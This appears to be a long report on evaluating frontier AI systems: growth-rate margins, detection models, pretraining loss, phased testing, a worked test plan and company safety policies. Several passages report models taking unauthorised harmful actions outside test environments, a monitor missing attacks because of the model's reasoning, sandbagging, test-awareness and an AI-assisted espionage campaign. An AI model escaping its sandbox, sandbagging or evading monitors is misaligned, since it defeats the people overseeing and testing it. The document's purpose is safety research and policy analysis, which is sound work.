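Anthropic partly separated the model's contribution by running other models in a simulated copy of the Mythos 5 exercise. Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action in roughly 80% of runs, while the newer Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 did so in about 30%. The newer models acted harmfully only after stating, correctly, that their surroundings were simulated, so the 30% may overstate how often they would do so on the real internet.

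The faulty connection cannot be the whole explanation either. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) mentions a separate AISI test in which Mythos 5 was deliberately given internet access and still took unauthorised actions online. METR has agreed to investigate the four incidents independently. The detailed analysis published in September is Anthropic's own and relies heavily on AI models to classify the transcripts.

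### An attack through an ordinary product

The 2026 incidents involved faulty set-ups, but a system can also do harm when it runs as its makers intended and its user is hostile. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) describes an operation that the company detected in mid-September 2025 and attributed to a Chinese state-sponsored group. Thoughtworks' *Anthropic AI espionage disclosure* identifies the tool as Claude Code, which Anthropic sells to the public. The Verge's *Hackers use Anthropic's AI model Claude once again* reports roughly 30 attacks on companies and governments, with as much as 80% to 90% of the work automated.

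The attackers combined a released model, a scaffold built for programmers, and their own choice of targets. Anthropic could examine the model and scaffold before release, but not the people who would use them. Smith (2025) reported in Fortune that Anthropic called the campaign the first documented large-scale cyberattack carried out mostly by AI. Thoughtworks notes that some security specialists were sceptical of the company's account.

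Even if the figures are right, readers cannot tell from them how much the scaffold added, because nobody has published a comparison with the model alone or with the group's earlier methods. The share of work automated is also a poor measure of the gain, because the work left to people would have become the bottleneck.

### A safety case that covered only the model

Google DeepMind tried to settle in advance whether Gemini 2.5 Pro could do serious harm inside the company by *scheming*, which means covertly pursuing goals that the developer did not intend. In 2025 it published a *safety case* on this question, a structured argument with evidence that a system is safe enough for a particular use.

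The argument was that a misaligned model would need both situational awareness and stealth at the level of the best humans to cause severe harm by scheming. DeepMind's tests indicated that the model lacked at least one of these, so it could not cause such harm. This approach avoids having to prove that a model's goals are good, which is harder. Lacking either ability is enough, so the conclusion still holds if one of the two sets of tests turns out to be wrong.

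Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues reviewed this argument in *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026). Six people each spent about a day a week on it for three months, with little contact with DeepMind. The objection most relevant here is that the tests covered only the model, while the conclusion was about a model working inside a company. The reviewers drew up their own list of 11 components that such a system would contain, including memory, tools, access controls, monitors and the people who assign and review the work.

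Some of these components could supply what the model lacks. For example, a bare model might be unable to work out which of its actions anyone checks. Working as an office assistant, it might then find in its saved notes that payments under a certain amount need no approval, which would give it some situational awareness that no test of the bare model had measured. Similarly, a scaffold that splits a job into many small steps could make a harmful plan hard to notice, even if the model is not especially good at concealment. Barrett and colleagues conclude that abilities relevant to scheming might emerge from the whole agent stack.

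Notes, memory and tools could plausibly raise the model's scores, but DeepMind did not test this. Its tests are public, so other researchers could repeat them with those additions. A large rise in scores would undermine the safety case, while a small one would support DeepMind's decision to concentrate on the model.

The reviewers also doubted that severe harm requires exceptional stealth. In 2024 a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed 8.5 million Windows computers. In 2012 a bad software release at the trading firm Knight Capital sent out millions of unintended orders in 45 minutes and lost the firm more than $460 million. Nobody was hiding anything in either case. Knight Capital's loss falls short of the reviewers' own economic threshold for severe harm, $1 billion, but the CrowdStrike case is strong evidence. If ordinary checks can miss a disastrous accidental change,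 they might also miss a deliberate one that looks like a mistake.

Another objection is that DeepMind expected its argument to hold for the model's immediate successors within about four months, but named no measurable sign that would show when it no longer held. The planning and awareness that would undermine the argument also make a product more useful, so the developer has a strong reason to improve them.

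Other criticisms carry less weight. The reviewers faulted the document for not proving that the model wasn't sandbagging, but almost no current capability test would meet that standard. They also judged the document as if it supported a decision to deploy, though they acknowledged that it may have been a research exercise. In that case, DeepMind could reasonably have left out the formal hazard lists the reviewers wanted. The document's failure to define the system is a problem either way, because readers can't tell whether the safety claim covers the model's memory and tools.

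### How often, and where the system ends

One weakness of the engineers' argument is that people study interactions most closely after something has gone wrong. An investigator who looks hard enough at any accident will find several parts that combined to cause it. This shows that interactions can matter, but not how often, and collections of accidents leave out the systems whose parts worked together without trouble.

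Estimates of how often a model does harm can differ widely, as the 2026 incidents show. Anthropic's July review found six harmful runs among 141,006, or about one in 23,500. The review missed a set of runs that contained a seventh. A wider search through roughly 481 million transcripts found nothing else as severe. In the simulated copy of the exercise, Mythos 5 did serious harm about 80% of the time. The low figure averages over many runs that probably gave the model no reason to leave its exercise, while the high one applies when the model can get out of the exercise and the task has no permitted solution. A tester also needs to know how common those conditions are, which neither figure measures.

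We don't know the total number of deliberate misuse operations, so we can't calculate a rate. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) covers cases in seven areas that the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026, but not the operations it missed.

Testers who have failure rates for the parts can multiply them only if the parts fail independently. Suppose the network seal fails in 1% of exercises, the model then attacks outside machines in 30% of those, and a monitor misses 10% of attacks. If these failures are independent, an attack goes unnoticed in 3 of every 10,000 exercises.

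But the model's failures and the monitor's failures may not be independent. One of Anthropic's monitors would have flagged only about 1% of Mythos 5's actions, because the model's written reasoning led it to treat everything as simulated. The monitor flagged about 50% when researchers showed it only the actions. If the reasoning behind the model's mistake always caused the monitor to fail too, undetected attacks would be ten times as common as they would be with independent failures, at 3 in 1,000. Testing the monitor on transcripts in which the model has already misjudged its situation would measure this directly and take much less work than testing every combination of parts.

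Testing the whole system is also hard when the system has no clear boundary. For Mythos 5, the whole would have had to include a public software registry, the scanners of 15 other organisations and one company's database, and nobody would have drawn the boundary there beforehand. Neumann and Singh observe that what counts as a part also depends on who is looking. An outside auditor can see a content-moderation service as a single component, while its owner sees a model, filters and queues of human reviewers. Weidinger and colleagues' outermost layer extends to society at large, which no developer can test in a lab.

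Leveson's idea of control can avoid this problem because it starts from the harm rather than the boundary. For the security exercises, the rule might be that a model under test must never reach a machine outside the exercise. Testers can list what enforces the rule, such as the network seal, the instructions about scope, the model's readiness to stop and the monitor, and test each one. Thinking about the whole system can therefore lead to a simple component test. For example, a short script that tried to contact an outside address would have exposed the open connection before any model ran.

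This works best for dangers that people have already thought of. NASA's engineers knew about the false touchdown signals, and Anthropic intended its exercises to have no internet access. People cannot write a rule against an ability that nobody has imagined, so testers also need to let complete systems attempt complete tasks and watch for anything unexpected.

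## When to test, what to test and which signals warn early

AI developers' systems keep improving between one round of tests and the next. If ability doubles every d months and tests come every T months, it grows between tests by a factor of

2^(T/d)

In February 2026, AISI estimated that the length of cyber tasks AI models can handle doubles every 4.7 months. At that rate, it would grow by a factor of about 2.4 between tests held six months apart. A developer whose newest model could handle one-hour tasks in January would by July have one that could handle tasks of nearly two and a half hours. Leaving out any single model moves AISI's estimate to between 4.1 and 5.0 months, so the factor stays between 2.3 and 2.8. Whether the trend will last is a bigger uncertainty.

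| Time between tests | Doubling every 8 months (AISI's earlier estimate) | Doubling every 4.7 months | Twice as fast as that |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 month | 1.1 times | 1.2 times | 1.3 times |
| 3 months | 1.3 times | 1.6 times | 2.4 times |
| 6 months | 1.7 times | 2.4 times | 5.9 times |
| 12 months | 2.8 times | 5.9 times | 34 times |

A break from trend comes on top of this growth, and so does whatever happens while people respond. If a jump is worth J months of progress and the safety team needs R months to strengthen its safeguards, the margin has to cover a factor of

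2^((T + J + R)/d)

Suppose the team needs three months to respond and wants to be ready for a jump of seven months, the size of Claude Mythos Preview's lead over the cyber trend. With tests every six months, the margin is a factor of 10.6. If the danger begins at tasks that take an expert 40 hours, the team has to act when its model reaches tasks of just under four hours. With monthly tests, the factor is 5.1 and the team can wait until about eight hours. Testing six times as often only roughly halves the margin, because more frequent tests don't shorten the jump or the response. For a 13-month jump, the top of Epoch AI's range for Mythos Preview, even a team that tests monthly would have to act at a little over three hours.

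These figures are rough, since Epoch AI measured the lead on a different set of tests from AISI's. They also assume that each test shows everything the model can do. When AISI raised its token cap, the length of tasks the best models could complete rose from 2 hours to 14, equivalent to as much as 13 months of progress on the 4.7-month trend. A developer that tests every month with too small a token budget can therefore underestimate its models by more than one that tests thoroughly twice a year.

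### A model of late detection

In *Quantifying detection rates for dangerous capabilities*, Bova, Di Stefano and Han (2024) worked out how late testers are likely to notice that a system has crossed a threshold. They place every test on a single scale of danger. The tests' *sensitivity* at each point on the scale is the rate at which they reveal that a system has reached that level. The testers' estimate is the highest level that any test has detected. In this model, a test never detects a level the system has not reached, so the estimate can be too low but not too high.

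If the sensitivity is a constant k, the chance that the tests have still not caught a system that is x units past the threshold is

e^(−kx)

With a sensitivity of 0.5, the tests miss a system 61% of the time if it is one unit past the threshold and 22% of the time if it is three units past. With a sensitivity of 2, they miss it 14% and 0.2% of the time.

In the paper's main example, the danger scale runs from 0 to 10, the threshold is at 5, and systems become one unit more dangerous at each step. Testers with sensitive tests notice the crossing half a step late on average, while testers whose tests are a quarter as sensitive notice it 1.5 steps late. If one step is a doubling at AISI's pace, those delays are about two months and seven months.

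Suppose both teams have hardly any tests above level 6, perhaps because severe tests are expensive to build. The team with the weaker tests then has a 40% chance of never noticing the crossing, up from just under 10%. If the threshold is well above the level where tests become scarce, both teams miss it more than 80% of the time. AISI's isolated challenges would be in this position with a 40-hour threshold, because the longest takes an expert 12 hours.

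The opposite mistake is to put all the effort into severe tests. A team that does so notices the crossing about a step later than it would with even coverage, and has little idea beforehand how close its systems are. Bova and colleagues therefore advise splitting the effort between tests near the current frontier, to track progress, and severe tests, to limit how late the team can discover the crossing.

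The numbers are illustrative, and two of the assumptions are doubtful. The first is that systems can be ranked on a single scale. GLM-5.2 matched a stronger model on isolated challenges but fell behind it on a long attack, so the order of two systems can depend on the test. The second is that the tests are independent, so that many weak tests add up to a strong one. If 20 independent tests each have a 20% chance of revealing an ability, all of them miss it about 1% of the time. If a shared cause, such as a poor scaffold or a sandbagging model, makes them all fail together, they miss it 80% of the time, however many there are.

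Bova and colleagues also list ways a good test can fail to help. A company under a deadline may dismiss the first warnings as false alarms and then write new tests to justify the dismissal. Danger may also follow an S-shaped curve, rising slowly for years and then steeply, so a team that built its tests during the slow part isn't ready for the steep part.

### Pretraining loss

The earliest possible signal is a model's loss on text it has not seen. Developers track this loss while they *pretrain* the model on a huge body of text, before anyone can give it a task. *Perplexity and Intelligence*, published in November 2026 by OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki, reports it as "log-perplexity" for the company's models since GPT-3.5, measured on code from OpenAI's own codebase. In the usual units, GPT-3.5's 0.99 means that the model was on average as uncertain as if it were choosing among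 2.7 equally likely tokens, and 0.76 corresponds to 2.1 tokens.

That small difference separates models with very different abilities. GPT-3.5 could hold a fluent conversation. GPT-4, at 0.91, could make good use of written reasoning steps. Below 0.8, OpenAI's models became strong at cybersecurity and mathematics, and one at about 0.76 began solving open mathematical problems in quick succession. Pachocki expects more new abilities between 0.70 and 0.68 but does not know which, and he stresses that nobody could tell beforehand which abilities would appear at which loss. Loss can therefore suggest when to test for new abilities, but not which ones to test for.

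It also shows how quickly the date is approaching. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026) fits two straight lines to OpenAI's 13 models. Loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year afterwards, seven times as fast. Going from 0.76 to 0.70 would take nearly three years at the old pace but less than five months at the new one.

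The new pace may not last. In *gw's Shortform*, gw (2026), a commenter on the forum LessWrong, thinks the line bends because OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years, and the delayed research and unused computing power from that period then went into one model. OpenAI itself credits long-term research and investment for most of the acceleration and automation for a smaller part. *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, by the newsletter writer thezvi, mentions that the company changed how it cuts text into tokens between GPT-4 and GPT-4o, and that Ord suspects the curve's shape is an artefact, though thezvi doubts this. If gw is right, the steep line is a poor forecast for 2027, but the models that arrived in 2026 were just as capable and left people just as little time to prepare.

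The misses are more serious. After pretraining, developers train models further with reinforcement learning, which does not change the pretraining loss. Kaplan (2026), Anthropic's chief science officer, made this objection on the company's behalf in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* and compared loss with a composite index of benchmark scores. The figures below come from a Chinese news report on his article, IT之家's *Anthropic 回应 OpenAI“AI 限速”倡议*.

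| OpenAI model | Pretraining loss | Capability index |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

An alarm set at a loss of 0.89 would have gone off for GPT-4.5 but not for o3, which was far more capable. In *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, Lorica (2026) attributes much of o3's gain over GPT-4o to reinforcement learning. thezvi points out that OpenAI's loss hardly moved in the almost three years between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2. A safety team that watched only loss would have missed most of the progress of that period.

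Another difficulty is that no one knows the lowest loss a model can reach, because some of what people write is unpredictable. Near that minimum, OpenAI expects the curve to flatten while each small improvement brings a larger gain in ability, so the curve would give little warning of large gains.

Testers can get a more specific signal from loss by measuring it on text from a particular field. The Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier Capability Assessments*, a technical report from an industry body of leading developers, suggests measuring perplexity, which is calculated from loss, on scientific or technical material during training, before ordinary benchmarks give useful results. If a model's predictions improve much faster on security code than on novels, testers have a reason to run the cyber tests earlier, though they still won't know what the model can do with a computer.

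### Indices and task lengths

A single benchmark usually stops being useful within one to three years because models reach the top score. Epoch AI therefore combines many benchmarks into the Epoch Capabilities Index to compare old models with new ones. Anthropic uses its own version, shown in the table above. Gains from reinforcement learning do show up in these indices. According to Epoch AI, the best score rose by 6 points a year among models that answer directly and by 14 points a year among those that reason at length.

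An index can still show an acceleration late or misstate its size. Epoch AI dates a 90% acceleration on its index to April 2024, while METR's measure of task length sped up by 40% in October 2024. Another index, built from a coding test that allowed only five attempts and no outside tools, showed no acceleration. Epoch AI suggests this is because recent training had not focused on that kind of problem. The agreement between the other two measures is therefore weaker evidence than it seems, since developers train for the kind of task that most benchmarks contain.

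Outsiders also see only released models. METR, with access to Anthropic's internal data, estimated that capabilities had advanced about twice as fast since October 2025 as before, with a range of 1.3 to 3 times. thezvi, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, notes that this was clear only with the unreleased models included. Even with those models included, dprkay (2026), in *dprkay's Shortform*, redrew the same points as a single jump with the Mythos models followed by a line 1.63 times as steep as before. A team needs to widen its margin once if it believes in the single jump, but needs to test more often from now on if it believes in the steeper line.

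An index is also an average, so a leap on one benchmark, such as a test of exploiting software flaws, barely moves it.

Task length is easier to connect to a threat, because attacks can also be measured by length. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that a model with a 12-hour horizon is expected to succeed at half of the tasks that take a human expert 12 hours, not that it can work alone for 12 hours. In early 2026, METR estimated a 12-hour horizon for Claude Opus 4.6, twice the estimate for the previous leader two months earlier, which looked like a jump.

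The apparent jump may not have been real. Lee (2026), in *Why it’s getting harder to measure AI performance*, reports that METR's interval ran from 5 to 66 hours, because the model had solved some of the hardest tasks in the suite and little remained to set an upper limit. That range spans 3.7 doublings, or more than 15 months of progress at the 4.2 months per doubling that AISI calculated from METR's data, so it could hide a seven-month jump or suggest one that had not happened. The choice of tasks also matters. When METR (2026) added tasks and changed its testing software in January, its estimates for many models moved, though mostly within the earlier intervals.

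Benchmarks can also exaggerate what models do at work. Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* compares METR's trend with OpenAI's records of its own employees' use of AI. From June to October 2026, the length of task that models completed 80% of the time grew far more slowly in those records than in METR's trend. METR's *Notes* includes a similar result from March, that software maintainers would reject about half of the code fixes that pass a standard benchmark's tests. This weakens the case that AI is about to replace programmers more than the case that it can break into computers, because maintainers care whether code is readable and fits the project, while an attacker needs it to work only once.

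### Three kinds of assessment

Loss, indices and task lengths are signs of general progress. Developers use more direct methods to decide whether a particular model is dangerous. The Frontier Model Forum divides these methods into three kinds.

A *relative capability assessment* compares the new model with one already judged safe. If the new model scores consistently lower on biology benchmarks than a model that people have used without harm, the developer can infer that it is no more dangerous. This method takes few resources and suits models well behind the frontier. But the older model's safety record reflects the scaffolds and token prices of its time, which may have changed. The Forum adds that a model with a new kind of ability, such as operating a computer, may need separate tests even if it scores lower on the usual benchmarks.

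A *bottleneck assessment* tests whether a model can provide an ability that experts think attackers need but lack. If novices fail to make biological weapons because they lack laboratory skills, testers check whether the model can guide a novice through a laboratory procedure. If it can't, the developer argues that the obstacle would remain even if everyone had the model. The argument depends on the experts having identified the right obstacle and on attackers having no way around it.

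In a *threat simulation assessment*, people or agents attempt a large part of an attack. For example, novices might attempt a harmless version of the main steps with and without the model. This method does not depend on a theory about bottlenecks, and it can test whether safeguards would work. But it is the slowest and most expensive method, and every simulation leaves something out.

Assessments usually run from the least demanding to the most demanding, with each leading to the next only if it fails to reassure. The Forum says that real assessments are less tidy and often overlap. Testers also have good reason to depart from the order deliberately. If they run simulations only on models that have failed the less demanding tests, they never find out how often those tests pass a model they should have failed. Running a full simulation now and then on a model that passed would let them estimate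 that rate.

| Signal | What it tracks | Likely false alarm | Likely miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pretraining loss | The whole model before later training | Catching up after a slow period; a change in how text is cut into tokens | Gains from reinforcement learning, scaffolds and larger budgets |
| Composite index | The average over many benchmarks | Training that happens to suit the benchmarks | One dangerous skill that rises alone |
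| Task-length trend | The longest checkable task a model usually finishes | A few long tasks that suit the model | Anything beyond the longest task in the suite |
| Bottleneck test | One ability that experts think attackers need | The ability arrives but another obstacle remains | A route around the obstacle |
| End-to-end simulation | Most of a complete attack | No defenders, a planted route, or cheating | An attack that fails now because of something easily fixed |

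### Testing during training

Testing is risky if the model is more capable than anyone expects. A developer might run thousands of queries on a half-trained model, letting it execute code in some and showing its output to employees in others. If the model had suddenly become very good at hacking, it could use one of those tests to escape before anyone had read the scores. In 2026, models left their test environments during security exercises, though the ones Anthropic studied were pursuing the task they had been given.

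Under a proposal for phased testing, the developer starts with tests that give the model almost no way to affect anything. The first might be 100 hard multiple-choice questions, with software that blocks any output except A, B, C or D. If the score is alarming, the developer pauses. If not, the model moves on to a slightly less restricted test, and only later gets access to tools, networks and human readers. Most developers already have suitable tests, so much of the work is putting them in the right order and adding alerts.

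The order also saves money, since a cheap test can show that an expensive one would be pointless. But a 100-question test gives a noisy score. A model whose true score is 60% will usually score between about 50% and 70%, so a five-point rise from one checkpoint to the next is weak evidence of improvement. Questions that leaked into the training data can also cause a false alarm.

The first phase would miss a model that deliberately answers badly. It might also miss a model with narrow skills that answers as well as it can, because an agent can be poor at exam questions but good at breaking into networks. Strict isolation also takes a lot of resources when the test is a 15-hour attack on a simulated company. Phased testing is therefore best at catching a broad, unconcealed jump in capability, which would also show up in the loss.

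### Why tests at release are not enough

A developer that tests thoroughly on release day has tested one checkpoint, in a few scaffolds, at that day's prices.

Later checkpoints can differ greatly from earlier ones, as the two versions of Mythos Preview did on AISI's simulated attacks. An index may barely reflect such differences. In METR's data on Anthropic, dprkay found two pairs of models that each seemed to be an earlier and a later checkpoint of the same system. The later ones scored only 1.6 or 1.7 points higher, about three weeks of progress.

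Other people can build new scaffolds at any time after a model's release. Goemans and colleagues want developers to watch for them on agent leaderboards and sites such as GitHub and Reddit, and to retest released models when a new technique appears. Developers could also pool what they learn about attackers. Forecasts may help with larger budgets, because an agent's performance often rises along a fairly regular curve as its budget grows. Goemans and colleagues think gains from scaffolds are harder to extrapolate. Even the current gain from secret data is difficult to estimate.

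A model could also change by itself. Current models are frozen before testing, so users get the model that testers saw. Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *When AI Systems Learn During Deployment, Our Safety Evaluations Break* (2026) considers *continual learning*, in which a model's parameters keep changing as people use it. Its example is a coding assistant that learns from which suggestions its users accept. Security researchers discuss software flaws with it, and it gets better at exploiting them. Other users, most of whom have honest reasons for their requests, push back when it refuses, and it gradually refuses less. It might also learn to recognise the formal style of safety tests and behave more carefully during them. After six months, the original test results no longer describe the model in use.

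The essay proposes limiting how far a model may drift from its tested version, re-testing it automatically when it passes that limit, and logging what it has learned. Regulators would monitor the model continuously instead of approving it once. One obstacle is that a model that learns from everything also learns from its tests. Another is that nobody has a reliable measure of drift, since a small change in the parameters can make a model comply with a request it used to refuse.

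In January 2026 the essay described continual learning at scale as a long way off for frontier models, partly because neural networks tend to lose old skills as they gain new ones. But part of the problem already exists. The office assistant can learn from its saved notes which payments nobody checks, and those notes accumulate after the test even though the model stays the same. Notes are easier to deal with than changes to the model, because someone can read and delete them.

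No test can cover everything that might be added later, so testers need to ask the narrower question that Goemans and colleagues describe, which is what an actor with given resources could achieve in a given time. Answering it requires a budget, and METR has tried something close to this for research. The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric* describes an experiment in which six models could each spend up to $10,000 trying to speed up the training of a small language model. METR estimated that people pay about $2,500 for each 1% of improvement, and looked for the budget below which the AI was better value. That budget ranged from nothing for the weakest models to $3,300 for the best. A tester could use the same method for cyberattacks, to find how much a criminal could spend before hiring an expert became the better choice.

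### A worked plan

A hypothetical company's last model could complete two-hour cyber tasks 80% of the time, well behind the leading models of late 2026. The company expects to train its next model for five months and then sell access to it for at least a year. The attacker it plans for is a criminal with a stolen account, $5,000 and a month. It decides that the danger begins when such a person could use the model to complete an attack that takes an expert 40 hours. It needs three months to strengthen its safeguards.

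Long attacks are expensive to test. At the price AISI paid for GPT-6.2 Astra's runs, about $2.30 per million tokens, a run of 100 million tokens costs $230, so the criminal can afford 21 of them. If each run independently has a 10% chance of success, there is an 89% chance that at least one succeeds. To be confident that the criminal's overall chance of success is under 10%, the company would need about 600 runs without a success, which would cost about $138,000 for one network and one scaffold. It cannot do that every month, so it uses cheaper tests to estimate how close the model is to the threshold, and acts well before the model reaches it.

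| Layer | When | Computing cost | What triggers the next step | What it would still miss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Loss on ordinary text and on security code | Every checkpoint | Almost nothing | Loss passes the last model's final value, or falls unusually fast on security code | Gains from reinforcement learning and scaffolds |
| 1,000 multiple-choice questions, one letter per answer | Weekly in training | $5 | A score clearly above the last model's | Skill with tools; deliberate failure |
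| 50 isolated security challenges, 10 attempts each | Monthly in training, then every three months | $2,900 | Task length of 8 hours in training, 6 hours after release | Weakness or strength in joining steps together |
| Two simulated networks, three scaffolds, 10 runs each | After a trigger, before release, then every three months | $13,800 | Any complete attack, or one that succeeds once a person supplies the weak step | Real defenders; targets unlike the simulation |
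| Watch on public scaffolds and prices | Weekly after release | Staff time only | A public scaffold adds 10 points on an agent benchmark, or prices halve | Private scaffolds and secret data |

The margin formula gives a trigger of eight hours with monthly tests and six hours with tests every three months. The six-hour trigger cautiously assumes that new scaffolds and budgets could improve a frozen model as fast as the overall trend.

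An alarm from the first three layers only brings forward the next test, so the company can take each one seriously even though some may be false. If each layer had a 5% chance of a false alarm every month, the company would have a better than even chance of at least one during five months of training. The company stops training or adds safeguards only on evidence from the challenges and the simulated networks. It writes down beforehand what it will do at each trigger, because a team facing a release date will find reasons to doubt the warning.

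Suppose pretraining ends with a slightly worse loss than the last model's and multiple-choice scores hardly change, so neither gives any warning. But in the fourth month, during reinforcement learning, the length of task the model can complete on the challenges rises from two hours to nine. After a short script confirms that the simulated networks have no connection to the internet, the company runs the model on them 60 times, and it never completes the attack. In most runs it finds a password on the first machine but has lost track of it by the third. An engineer then runs 20 more attempts, supplying the password each time the model needs it, and 12 succeed. A simple memory tool, which an outsider could write in an afternoon, would probably have the same effect. So although the model has never completed an attack unaided, the company installs its safeguards before release.

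Those 20 assisted runs cost $4,600. Without them, the end-to-end test would have produced a score of zero, which would have seemed reassuring. The challenges gave the company a reason to run the networks early. Otherwise, it would have had no reason to run them until just before release, which would have left it weeks instead of months.

Computing costs just under $150,000 over the five months and the following year, with two full rounds on the networks during training and two unscheduled rounds afterwards. Staff cost more, because AISI's latest range took five months to build and somebody has to read the records of successful runs to check for cheating.

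The plan assumes that the model doesn't behave differently when it recognises a test, and that is becoming harder to assume. In a November 2026 study listed in METR's *Notes*, which covered 19 tests of models' behaviour and 36 of their ability, recent models were increasingly able to tell the two kinds apart, often because an environment looked fake. The plan also covers only one company's model acting alone, so it would miss an attack in which that model handled one stage and other companies' agents did the rest. And it tests only for dangers that someone has already thought of, such as cyberattacks. To look for abilities that nobody has listed, the company could give each month's checkpoint a few open-ended jobs in a sealed environment and have people read what it does. It could also keep one simulated network unused until the week before release, because developers cannot tune a model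 to a test they have never run.

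## What company policies and laws require to be tested

Like the hypothetical company, real AI companies choose most of their own tests and triggers. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* lists twelve developers that have published policies for severe risks, including Anthropic, OpenAI, the chipmaker Nvidia, and the Korean internet company Naver. Laws in Europe and California now require the largest developers to have such a policy but let them decide most of the details.

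### Three company policies

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind all base their policies on capability thresholds. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) reached version 3.4 on 8 July 2026. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) is in its second version, dated 15 April 2025. Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) reached version 3.1 on 17 April 2026. The last column below gives Google DeepMind's testing rules from version 3.0, which version 3.1 reorganised and extended.

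| Question | Anthropic, v3.4 | OpenAI, v2 | Google DeepMind, v3.0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model or system? | Models, but one threshold depends on a system's access and on how much people rely on it | Models and agents | Models with scaffolds added |
| What triggers a new assessment? | A much more capable release, a riskier internal model, and a report every 3 to 6 months | A new frontier model or agent, an unexpected jump, or a big change in how people can use a model | Regular tests, with extra ones after an exceptional jump |
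| How much elicitation? | No fixed standard | Best available scaffolds and settings, on a version that rarely refuses | Scaffolds like those in likely products |
| What margin? | No fixed margin | No fixed margin, but results count as a lower bound | An alert level meant to go off before the next test |
| Use inside the company? | Yes, for sabotage and automated research | Yes, for significant agents and the most dangerous models | Yes, for large-scale use in AI research |

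OpenAI's rules come closest to requiring tests of what an attacker could do with the whole system. Because the company treats one round of tests as a lower bound, it has to reassess a released model if a change, such as letting customers fine-tune it, makes the old assessment out of date. But when an outsider publishes a better scaffold, OpenAI promises only to watch for new techniques and reassess as needed, with no deadline.

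The policy has had at least one serious trial. OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) describes a few days of tests in August on Astra, a model it had not yet released. OpenAI concluded from the results that it could not rule out "critical" cyber ability, the higher of its two levels, and announced this the next day. At that level, it requires safeguards during development as well as before release. The public learned of the risk before release, but the company had little or no advance warning of the ability, because the model that may have had it already existed when the tests were run.

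The review *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* welcomed the framework's attention to misaligned models inside the company, but objected that OpenAI does not state how sure it must be that its safeguards work, which leaves the company to decide when it has done enough.

A model can cross one of the thresholds in Anthropic's policy without changing. The threshold applies to AI systems that people rely on heavily, that have extensive access to sensitive assets, and that have some ability to act on their own and deceive. If Anthropic's engineers began using the office assistant to run the training of their next model, the assistant could tamper with its successor, even though its parameters and test scores would be the same as before. A rule based only on the model's abilities would not account for this new risk.

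Google DeepMind has the clearest equivalent of the margin calculation. It sets alert levels low enough that a model should trigger one before it could reach a critical level between two rounds of tests, and it can test more often if progress speeds up. Version 3.1 of its framework (Google DeepMind, 2025) added "tracked capability levels" in some areas, alongside the critical ones. frontierrisk, in *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, called this an improvement but found the new governance section thin, with little outside check on the company's judgement.

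### The numbers that disappeared

Earlier versions of these policies were more specific. Anthropic's first, from September 2023, required tests every three months and a sixfold buffer in *effective compute*, which is training compute adjusted for better algorithms. It also set aside 1% of compute for elicitation. In October 2024 the company replaced this with a full assessment after a fourfold increase in effective compute, or after six months of accumulated improvements made after training. Its February 2026 rewrite removed those triggers. In May 2024 Google DeepMind aimed to test after every sixfold increase in effective compute and every three months of fine-tuning progress, but later versions of its policy leave the timing to judgement.

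Anthropic had practical reasons for some of the changes. In an October 2024 entry on its public page about the policy, the company admitted several failures (Anthropic, 2026). One set of tests was three days late. Some tests lacked basic techniques, such as letting the model reason step by step or taking the best of several attempts. The tests in one field were not designed to establish the sixfold buffer, because the company's methods could not predict it with confidence. Anthropic also found that testing every three months made its teams rush, which is a good argument for longer intervals.

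A compute trigger has an advantage over a requirement to report every three to six months, though, because it makes testing more frequent when progress speeds up. Anthropic illustrates normal progress with effective compute that grows ninefold a year. At that rate, a fourfold increase takes about seven and a half months. If progress were twice as fast, it would take less than four months, so the company would have to test twice as often under the same rule.

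The trigger for six months of accumulated improvements was also important, because it was the only rule that required a new assessment when a model stayed the same but the scaffolds around it improved. Anthropic's Risk Reports partly replace it, because each one covers every model the company offers to the public. But the policy doesn't require the company to run new tests on an old model for the report.

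In 2024 Anthropic thought the unproven buffer posed minimal risk because capabilities were improving fairly smoothly with scale. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) lists among the limits of its own argument that relevant capabilities "might change suddenly with scale". This weakens the assumption behind dropping the buffer, but the company has not restored the buffer.

Anthropic's current policy does have one trigger designed for sudden gains. Anthropic will treat the threshold for automated AI research as crossed if general progress doubles in speed and automation plausibly explains much of the change. The baseline is the fastest progress over at least three generations of models, before AI contributed much to the work. METR estimates that Anthropic's models are improving at about twice the earlier pace, with a range of 1.3 to 3 times. That range is too wide to show whether progress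 has doubled, and the estimate doesn't show how much of the speed-up came from automation.

Crossing a threshold also has weaker consequences than it once did. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* notes that the original policy committed the company to pause if it could not put adequate safeguards in place. Anthropic now promises to delay only in certain circumstances, for example if it has a clear lead or if all its rivals have strong safety measures. It argues that if careful developers stopped alone, the least careful would set the pace. That may be right, but it means that even a perfectly timed warning might not lead Anthropic to pause.

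### Europe, California and the White House

The EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, describes how developers of the most powerful models can meet their duties under the EU's AI Act. Companies may decline to sign it, as Meta did, but the Act still binds them. California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier AI Act, took effect in January 2026. Its strictest duties apply to companies with more than $500 million in annual revenue that train models with more than 10^26 operations. The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, from 29 September 2026, is voluntary.

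| Question | EU Code of Practice | SB 53 | White House Accord |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model or system? | Models, with tools and scaffolds that match expected use | Models | Models, and the company's own controls |
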